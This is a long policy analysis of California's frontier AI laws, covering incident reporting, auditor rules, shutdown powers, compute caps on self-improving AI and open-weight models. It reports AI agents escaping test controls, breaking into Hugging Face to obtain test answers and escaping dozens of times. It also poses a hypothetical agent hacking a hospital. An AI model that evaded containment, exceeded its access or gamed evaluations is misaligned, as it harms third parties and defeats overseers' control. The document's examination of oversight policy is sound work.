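Suppose a large developer is testing a new AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, in data centers in California and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that the agent broke into a hospital's network over the weekend and changed drug doses, and that a patient became seriously ill. Both states require a report because the developer lost control of a frontier model and someone suffered bodily injury. The agent also left itself a way into other hospitals, so the danger is still imminent.

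| Deadline | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | The developer tells an appropriate authority, such as the police | The developer tells a law enforcement or public safety agency |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Nothing further is due | The Department of Financial Services office receives a report |
| Tuesday, March 16 | OES receives a report | Nothing further is due |
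| January 2028 | The legislature and governor receive anonymized totals | The legislature and governor receive anonymized totals, with any advice on changing the law |

If the engineers had already cut off the agent's access and nobody else was in danger, the 24-hour rule would not apply. The developer would still have to report to New York's office by Thursday, but it could wait until March 16, twelve days later, to report to OES, even if its headquarters were in San Francisco.

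The gap can grow because the two reporting periods start at different points. New York's starts when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California's starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. If the engineers strongly suspected on March 1 that the agent had made the patient ill but confirmed it only on March 8, New York's deadline would still be March 4, but the developer could argue that California's was March 23.

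New York's office may share a report with other government agencies, so it could warn California on the third day, but it doesn't have to. If states routinely shared reports, California would get most of the benefit of New York's shorter deadline without passing a new law. More people would also have access to sensitive reports.

Most people would learn very little from either system. In California, nobody can obtain the report through a public records request, and the totals published ten months later need not identify the company or the hospital. SB 53 does not list hospitals among the bodies that OES may forward a report to, so other hospitals would depend on a warning from an agency that had received it. The California Legislature justified the secrecy on the grounds that releasing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response. That makes sense while other hospitals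 still have the flaw the agent used, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the company's name a year later.

### Staff and evidence in the first year

The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give OES only two of its 1,914 positions, and $618,000 a year, to set up and run both reporting channels, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget proposed slightly more, three positions and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan the rescue of household pets in evacuations. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for its work on SB 53. Both offices' money would come from the state's General Fund rather than from fees on developers.

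Two people may be enough to read a few reports a year, and they can get help from the state's cybersecurity center, which OES also oversees. OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study. But two people could not examine developers' claims in any depth, even if the law let them.

California has not yet published a count of incident reports. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, lists a first due date of January 1, 2027, and no filings. The count will be hard to interpret when it appears, because a total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to report, or that the definition of an incident excluded what did happen.

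Research on the first year has so far been more useful on design than on results. Ziosi and colleagues treat basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They conclude that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The writers have inside knowledge of the subject, which is a reason to value their judgment but also to discount it a little. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 expert report and has since moved to Anthropic, a company the law regulates.

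In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, reaches a similar view. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both works defend the approach mainly by argument, because there has been little experience to measure. The best test so far was an incident in the summer of 2026.

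### What the law missed in the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, in July 2026. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes. OpenAI acknowledged on August 26 that experimental models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

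This was close to what the legislature had in mind when it passed SB 53. Its findings name both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and the statute lists "evading the control" of a developer as one of three routes to catastrophe. Yet the state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Under that wording, the break-in does not count as the first or third kind of incident, because no account of it mentions a death or injury. It does not count as the second kind either, because no account suggests harm near the scale of a catastrophic risk.

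The fourth kind comes closest, but it requires deception of the developer. An agent that finds a hole in a network barrier has defeated a control but may not have deceived anyone. The exception for tests is also open to dispute. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking ability, and a lawyer could argue about whether that made it a test designed to bring out an escape. The episode must also have shown a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did, when it decides whether to file.

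New York's deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, would not have helped, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, which the state's law defines in nearly the same way. Illinois modeled its law substantially on the other two, as Latham & Watkins point out, so it may have the same gap.

SB 53 also requires OpenAI's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and it requires the company to follow that framework. If OpenAI assessed that risk, it had to send OES a summary. The state could have used the summary to spot the danger before July or to understand the attack afterwards, but the public would not have seen it.

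Other rules appear to have the same weakness. A separate incident in May 2026 involved RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI did not report it under the European Union's AI Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which events the Act's reporting duty covers. It recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

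The episode changed some positions. By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said that SB 53, the narrower of the two, had been a mistake. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations that followed in November include wider incident reporting.

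### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. These are general laws, and the nuisance provisions long predate AI. Xinhua's account mentions no claim under SB 53.

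The choice affects what the state can win. In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. It also seeks the return of any money improperly obtained, the surrender of related profits, and binding orders to stop the alleged practices, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order that changed how it tests models would probably matter more than a fine under either law.

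According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents under test had escaped its control more than 80 times, but it had told the public about only 27 of those cases. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" and of answering subpoenas largely with public material. Both claims can be true, since a company can admit to a number of incidents while refusing to hand over the details.

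No court has ruled on these allegations, and some of the 80 incidents may have been minor. OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

If the count is right, investigators with a subpoena learned of dozens of failures that the public had not heard about and SB 53 may not have required anyone to report. Under a broader definition, these failures would have been reported to OES. But OES has money for two people and would have received more than 80 reports from one company, so California would have to pay for more staff if it widened the reporting duty.

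### Does the state only collect companies' descriptions of themselves?

Critics raised this objection well before the summer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that "mere transparency is insufficient." Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the statute with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only "partial or vague alignment."

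The text of SB 53 supports much of this. A developer writes the framework it must follow, and can loosen it later if it publishes a justification. Even provisions that sound like outside checks may only require a description. For example, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists independent assessments among the things a framework must include, but the statute only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties. A company might well comply by writing that it seldom uses them and explaining why.

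Defenders reply that disclosure is valuable because nobody yet knows which rules would work. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experiment while giving the state the data it needs to address risks as they emerge. The libertarian group adds that the law's value will depend on how the state implements it. The law also addresses Wiener's complaint that voluntary commitments are unenforceable, because a large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its framework or misleads the public about following it.

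The Hugging Face case supports part of each argument. The state's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on comparing the company's public statements with the facts, and requiring more public statements makes that easier. But the state also needed the power to demand the facts, which came from the Attorney General's general authority over business. The Attorney General used that power two months after the attack, and this led to a dispute over documents. Incident reporting did not give the state the data it needed on the year's best-known incident, because the state itself thought no report was due.

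The gap could therefore come more from how the law is drafted than from its reliance on disclosure. A disclosure law could require companies to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not someone is hurt, and could let the receiving office ask follow-up questions. Ziosi and colleagues want California to keep its existing approach and build stronger verification around it. Better reporting would still not satisfy critics who think companies should not set their own safety standards at all.

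Illinois will soon provide some evidence on how a middle course works. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each large developer's compliance every year. Part of the result will become public, so readers can compare the company's own account with the auditor's findings.

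## Should a state body set standards, license auditors and order shutdowns?

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither lets California set safety standards for AI models, make a developer hire an auditor, or shut a model down. Ten weeks later the state's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, made nonbinding recommendations that the state take all three powers.

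### The commission that dropped out of SB 813

SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private organizations to regulate AI. An early version, recorded in CalMatters' history of the bill, would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Because that protection was valuable, developers would have had reason to buy it from the least demanding certifier.

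The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue businesses, both opposed the bill.

Later versions dropped the presumption and put the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, a public body, in charge. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes who would have filled the commission's seven seats. The governor would have appointed five members: one from an AI business with more than 100 workers, one from a smaller AI business, an academic who had researched AI safety, and one representative each of civil society and workers. The president of the state accountancy board and the Attorney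 General, or people they chose, would have held the other two seats.

The commission would have written two kinds of standard. Minimum compliance standards would have let auditors check whether a system met California law. Advanced safety standards would have been for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. Each advanced standard would have had to address foreseeable misuse, the developer's precautions, the need for monitoring after release, and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given whom the system might harm and how badly.

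None of this became law. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed their removal the next day. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the amended bill 37 to 0. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the result as a "voluntary flexible framework." Some summaries still in circulation are based on older versions and describe the commission as part of the act.

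Without state standards, California's auditors will have few state requirements to check AI companies against. AB 1405 directs them to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. An auditor of a frontier developer can also use the text of SB 53 and the developer's own framework, even if that framework is weak.

### Registered auditors and independent verification organizations

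The two laws create two kinds of auditor. AB 1405 covers anyone who checks whether a company has the controls that state law requires. SB 813 covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess the risks of an AI system or model.

| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| How an auditor qualifies | It files information and pays a fee | It applies and meets criteria that the agency has yet to write |
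| Agency's deadline in the statute | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2028 |
| Agency's deadline under the governor's order | December 1, 2027 | May 1, 2027 |
| Who has to take part | Anyone selling compliance audits from January 1, 2029 | Nobody |

Auditors can register without proving their skill. Under the enacted text of AB 1405, published by CalMatters, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that names the standards it uses. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The law is stricter about conflicts of interest.

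Suppose three former employees of a large frontier developer open an auditing firm in 2029, and the developer hires it to audit its compliance with SB 53. An engineer who helped write the developer's safety framework and left nine months ago cannot work on the audit, because the law bars anyone who had a material part in the audit's subject matter during the previous 12 months, but a colleague who left 14 months ago can. If the founders still own shares in the developer, the firm will probably have to refuse the job. None of them may discuss employment with the developer while working on the audit, but they can accept an offer the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

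The auditor's report must describe any deficiencies and suggest fixes where appropriate. It must also list whatever the auditor could not assess, including gaps in its access to the system, so a developer can't present a narrow audit as a complete one. But the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of most of these requirements, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. Those rules cover independence in detail, but an accounting license is little evidence that someone can test a language model.

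An auditor that wants to become an IVO must also send the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, its skill in assessing risk, and its independence from the companies it examines. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, for reasons that include lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the act does not require it to report its findings.

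A developer might still hire an IVO because an audit could help it in court. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard "identified" under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard, or how, and that companies might feel forced to buy audits as a legal defense. It wanted the bill to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted text includes neither clarification, so a court will probably have to decide what "identified" means.

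### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside audits can expose problems that a company does not want to fix. The Assembly committee gives an example from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied its flight-booking program to other airlines. An audit found that the program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage.

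An auditor that depends on its client may be less willing to report such things. SB 813 lets IVOs charge market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to pass a client, but the auditor still wants its contract renewed. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit auditor METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

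Under the November recommendations, the state would license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that lost their independence or technical competence. It would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer chose who examined them. Assignment is a more direct remedy than licensing for the problem Saurous described. It is also harder for the state, which would need to know which auditors were good at testing for biological risks and which at testing for loss of control. Developers would have to show their most sensitive work to a firm they had not picked.

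### From the September order to the December bills

Newsom began planning stronger rules nine days after he signed the two laws. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated September 18, cites people's apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and hacking by AI agents that in some cases went unnoticed for months. It told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and advise him by November 16 on at least four ideas:

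- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits;
- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking continually that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more kinds of loss of control.

The order also brought forward the agency's deadlines under both auditing laws. It did not change the date when AB 1405 starts barring unregistered auditors from selling compliance audits, so the register could be open for 13 months before any auditor has to join it.

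The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Another adviser, Stanford professor Rob Reich, said a frontier developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. The table compares existing law with the report's main recommendations, as the Governor of California's office and Lost Coast Outpost describe them.

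| Subject | Law in December 2026 | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
| Outside testing | Voluntary | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The Attorney General can ask a court for an order | Developers prove they can shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
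| Incident reports | Due in 15 days | Due in 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Automated AI research | Large developers summarize their assessments of risk from internal use | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who manage critical risks | Protection for contractors and former employees too |

The wider definition of an incident matters more than the shorter deadline, because California concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable.

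Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority." He gave less detail on standards but said companies "do not get to grade their own safety" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers rather than wait. In early December, Newsom said he would issue another order so agencies could prepare for the new rules before they passed (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

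California lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session. They include proposals to place state evaluators in large laboratories and to make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). A package described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI. The legislature doesn't start its main work until January 4, so any of these bills could change or fail.

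### An order that takes effect before a court can review it

The shutdown power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Requiring a tested shutdown procedure would probably do more, because the requirement would apply all the time. It would also be harder to meet than it sounds, because an agent that has broken into other companies' computers may keep running programs there after the developer turns off its own servers. An IVO testing the procedure would have to check for that. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither a procedure nor an order can recall the copies other people hold.

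An immediate order would bind the company before any judge had reviewed the evidence. American law usually gives people notice and a hearing before the government takes or disables their property, but makes exceptions for emergencies. In 1908, the US Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong.

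A frontier model is a harder case than rotten poultry because experts may disagree about whether it is dangerous, and a shutdown would interrupt service to every customer, perhaps including hospitals. A later court victory would not restore the service those customers lost. But an AI agent can do a lot of damage in the days or weeks a court might take to hear both sides.

Whether a shutdown order is justified depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose a shutdown costs users $100 million a day and might prevent a $10 billion disaster. A one-day shutdown is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1 percent. A 30-day shutdown costs $3 billion, so the chance would have to be above 30 percent. An official with weak but alarming evidence might reasonably order a one-day shutdown but not a 30-day one. This favors orders that expire within days unless a judge extends them, with stronger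 evidence required for each extension.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the November report's guidance on emergency shutdowns as detailed. The legislature still has to decide which official can issue an order, what evidence that official needs, and which essential services can keep running.

### A cap on automated AI research

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor without human input, and the successor does the same. If each generation worked faster than the last, models could change more quickly than companies or agencies could test them. In the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues list this possibility among the challenges that California's current law will not be enough to meet.

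Bullock called the November proposal a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's office describes a looser power to cap it, which the state could hold in reserve. If developers disclosed how much computing power they use to automate AI development, as recommended, officials would have some basis for deciding when to impose a cap.

State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta want to go further. Their bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the computing resources that developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, cap the share of their computing power that can go to this work, and require independently verified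 monthly safety reports. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) would adjust the caps every quarter.

A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for automated research would still let the amount grow. Under a 10 percent cap, a company with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for this research. If it doubled its chips within a year, it could use 200,000. To hold the amount steady, OES would have to cut the cap to 5 percent. It could do this through the regular adjustments, but it would need reliable figures for each company's total computing power.

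A cap on using AI to build AI would also need a workable definition of what counts. An engineer who asks a model to write a test script is using AI to build AI, and so is a company whose agents plan and run experiments for weeks without supervision. A broad definition would restrict ordinary programming, while a narrow one would let a company avoid the cap by keeping a person nominally in charge. Safety researchers may also want AI systems to search for flaws in other AI systems, and a cap that counted this work could slow the tests that regulators need.

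The case for a cap is that it would give slower institutions time to catch up. That time is more useful if the state spends it building better tests, and if competitors outside its reach do not take the lead.

### The aviation model

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued for a regulator stronger than any then in state law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the essay at length. Amodei wrote that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here," so requiring companies to disclose their safety practices was no longer enough. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Governments oversee the safety of those products, and Amodei wanted an agency for AI like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies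 aircraft designs before airlines can fly them and can ground a fleet later.

A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The regulator could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on testing. Engineers can bend an aircraft wing until it breaks and calculate how much stronger it is than any flight requires. Nobody can yet calculate a similar safety margin against a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic itself wrote in 2024 that it was "not obvious" what standards would be appropriate, and that developers and governments would have to learn by building prototypes. Amodei argues for moving faster because the danger has grown, but that does not show that the tests have improved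 enough. Still, aviation regulators also started before the science was mature. US officials certified their first aircraft design in 1927, when the industry was young and crashes were common.

Amodei's plan covers only models above a compute threshold, while California's November report proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. But Amodei's plan would let a regulator block a model's release. The governor's summary includes testing before release and emergency shutdown, but no general requirement for state approval.

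Anthropic also published a proposal on independent evaluators that goes beyond either of California's auditing laws. An evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review saying whether the redactions were justified. Such rules might suit Anthropic, which could meet them more easily than some rivals, but they would also expose its own risk reports to criticism.

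Supporters of a ballot initiative tried to bypass the legislature and create a powerful state regulator, the California AI Safety Commission. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of proposed measures, reviewed the plan in January. The commission would have been an independent body with authority over companies of a certain size that do substantial AI research and development in the state. The initiative appears to have failed. The November report builds on SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 rather than a new commission, and Becker's bill would assign the new duties it creates to OES.

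### Can the state do the work?

OES is a strange choice to set limits on AI research. The governor's budget proposed only two positions for its existing duties under SB 53. Under the new proposals, it could receive many more incident reports, on a much shorter deadline, while recalculating five companies' research caps every three months. Someone in the state government would need to be ready to judge within hours whether a model was dangerous enough to shut down.

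Defenders of the IVO system reply that most of the expertise can come from outside, since the state does not have to test models if it can pick good testers. That helps with routine checks, but picking good testers takes knowledge too. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for IVOs and does not require proof that their methods work. It would prefer California to rely on international bodies, and notes that one committee of the International Organization for Standardization has already published more than 20 AI standards. The act partly accommodates this preference by directing the agency to align with existing standards where practicable.

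The Alliance also called the whole system premature, because the legislature had not decided which AI systems need an audit or what an audit should examine. That objection was reasonable in August, when California did not require frontier developers to hire auditors. But Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If California waited for its own mandate before deciding which auditors were competent, it would need good auditors immediately and have no system for choosing them.

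Industry's influence is harder to remove, because AI companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge. AI businesses would have held two of the seven seats on the abandoned commission. The enacted SB 813 reserves no seats for them, but the working groups that help identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. The act lets the agency consult consumer and labor groups "as appropriate." The commission might have offered better protection against industry influence in this respect, since it guaranteed seats to workers and civil society.

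People also move between advising the state and working for AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 expert report, was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer when he welcomed the state's new recommendations in November. Such moves are not improper, and a regulator benefits from advisers who understand the industry, but they make it more important for officials to publish their reasons for choosing a standard or an auditor.

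### What small companies would pay

Most of SB 53's duties do not apply to smaller companies. The November report's baseline standards would apply to every AI company, and the governor's office did not say in its summary of the report how the burden would vary with size. A small company that adapts an existing model for dentists could follow a short list of basic rules but could not easily afford outside testing at every stage of development.

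Auditors may have to pay for the state's register. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that running the register under an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 20 auditors registered and the fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $250,000 a year. Small auditors would leave the market, and the rest would pass the cost on to the companies they audit. The state could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

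The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. That could help start-ups and universities that can't afford enough computing power. But a start-up that had to buy an audit would pay the surcharge too, and might wait years for time on the cluster.

Amodei's plan and the Becker bill largely avoid the problem by covering only the most powerful models or the five fastest-moving laboratories. The legislature could limit outside testing in the same way and keep the rules for everyone else short enough to follow without hiring an auditor.

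## How useful and how dangerous are open-weight frontier models?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly as capable as the best closed models on the market had been three to seven months earlier. They often cost much less, and they can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. Researchers have measured prices, the lag and hacking ability in some detail, but there is much less evidence of harm outside the laboratory.

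### The open-weight letter

The letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed in July 2026 makes the broadest case for openness. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, and they argue that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also think openness can improve security, because more people can look for a model's weaknesses and defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'.

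The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They still want lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to favor protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms." That standard suits a product that a company can recall, but the harms of an open-weight model may be demonstrated after thousands of people already have the files.

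The letter contains no measurements, and some signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. But OpenAI and Google, which sell closed frontier models, also signed. The list had passed 270 names when Microsoft closed it, and Anthropic is not on it. Hugging Face signed in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The intrusion supports the letter's point that closed models can fail dangerously too.

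### What researchers have measured of the benefits

Lower price is the easiest benefit to measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, signed the letter, but a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found even larger savings. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The tasks tested hacking skill, so attackers can make the same saving.

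Customers use open-weight models on a large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume may have grown since then.

Running a model on one's own machines keeps data private but can be expensive. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, the numbers that make up its weights). At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. To run Kimi K3, most small organizations would have to rent servers and trust the company that owned them with their data.

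Small open models reach more people. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models under a license that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. These models are far less capable than frontier models, so a rule limited to the frontier would not affect them. They give a state good reason to support open AI in general, but they are a weak argument against restricting the most powerful releases.

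Open weights help researchers mainly by freeing them from the developer's terms. AISI uses them for some safety research that it could not do through an API. In July 2026, before Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, AISI tested the model with CAISI, the US federal testing center. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests.

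The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker than it seems, because a programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, while researchers can explain only fragments of what a large model's weights do. Information about the training data would help, but developers usually withhold it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller openness is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland has released a model's weights, data and training code together.

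### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a closed model on the market first reached its score. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on November 4, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models that day with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

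Other measures give similar or slightly longer lags. Epoch AI, whose index also combines many tests, found an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and found a lag of 4.4 months, which means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. On hacking alone, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, found a lag of six to seven months in October. The later of AISI's two estimates, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), was published on December 8 and found that the new Kimi model performed about as well as a closed model from June.

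| Ability | Leading open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, US models only, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, average from January 2026 | Varied | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Hacking, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months, from June to the release of the weights | AISI |

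Open models have kept pace with closed ones but have not clearly caught up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The lag in hacking ability did shrink, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months by July 2026. AISI thinks it has broadly held since then.

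These figures have two limits. Cloutier and colleagues warn that each benchmark is specific to an era, so no single set of tests can fairly compare models over several years. The lags also exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the most capable models in existence are further ahead than the table shows.

Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay five months behind closed ones. If closed models improve quickly, the public will be able to download much stronger hacking tools next year than this year.

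### The marginal-risk test

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess the marginal risk of an open model in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Bommasani later helped to write California's expert report. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
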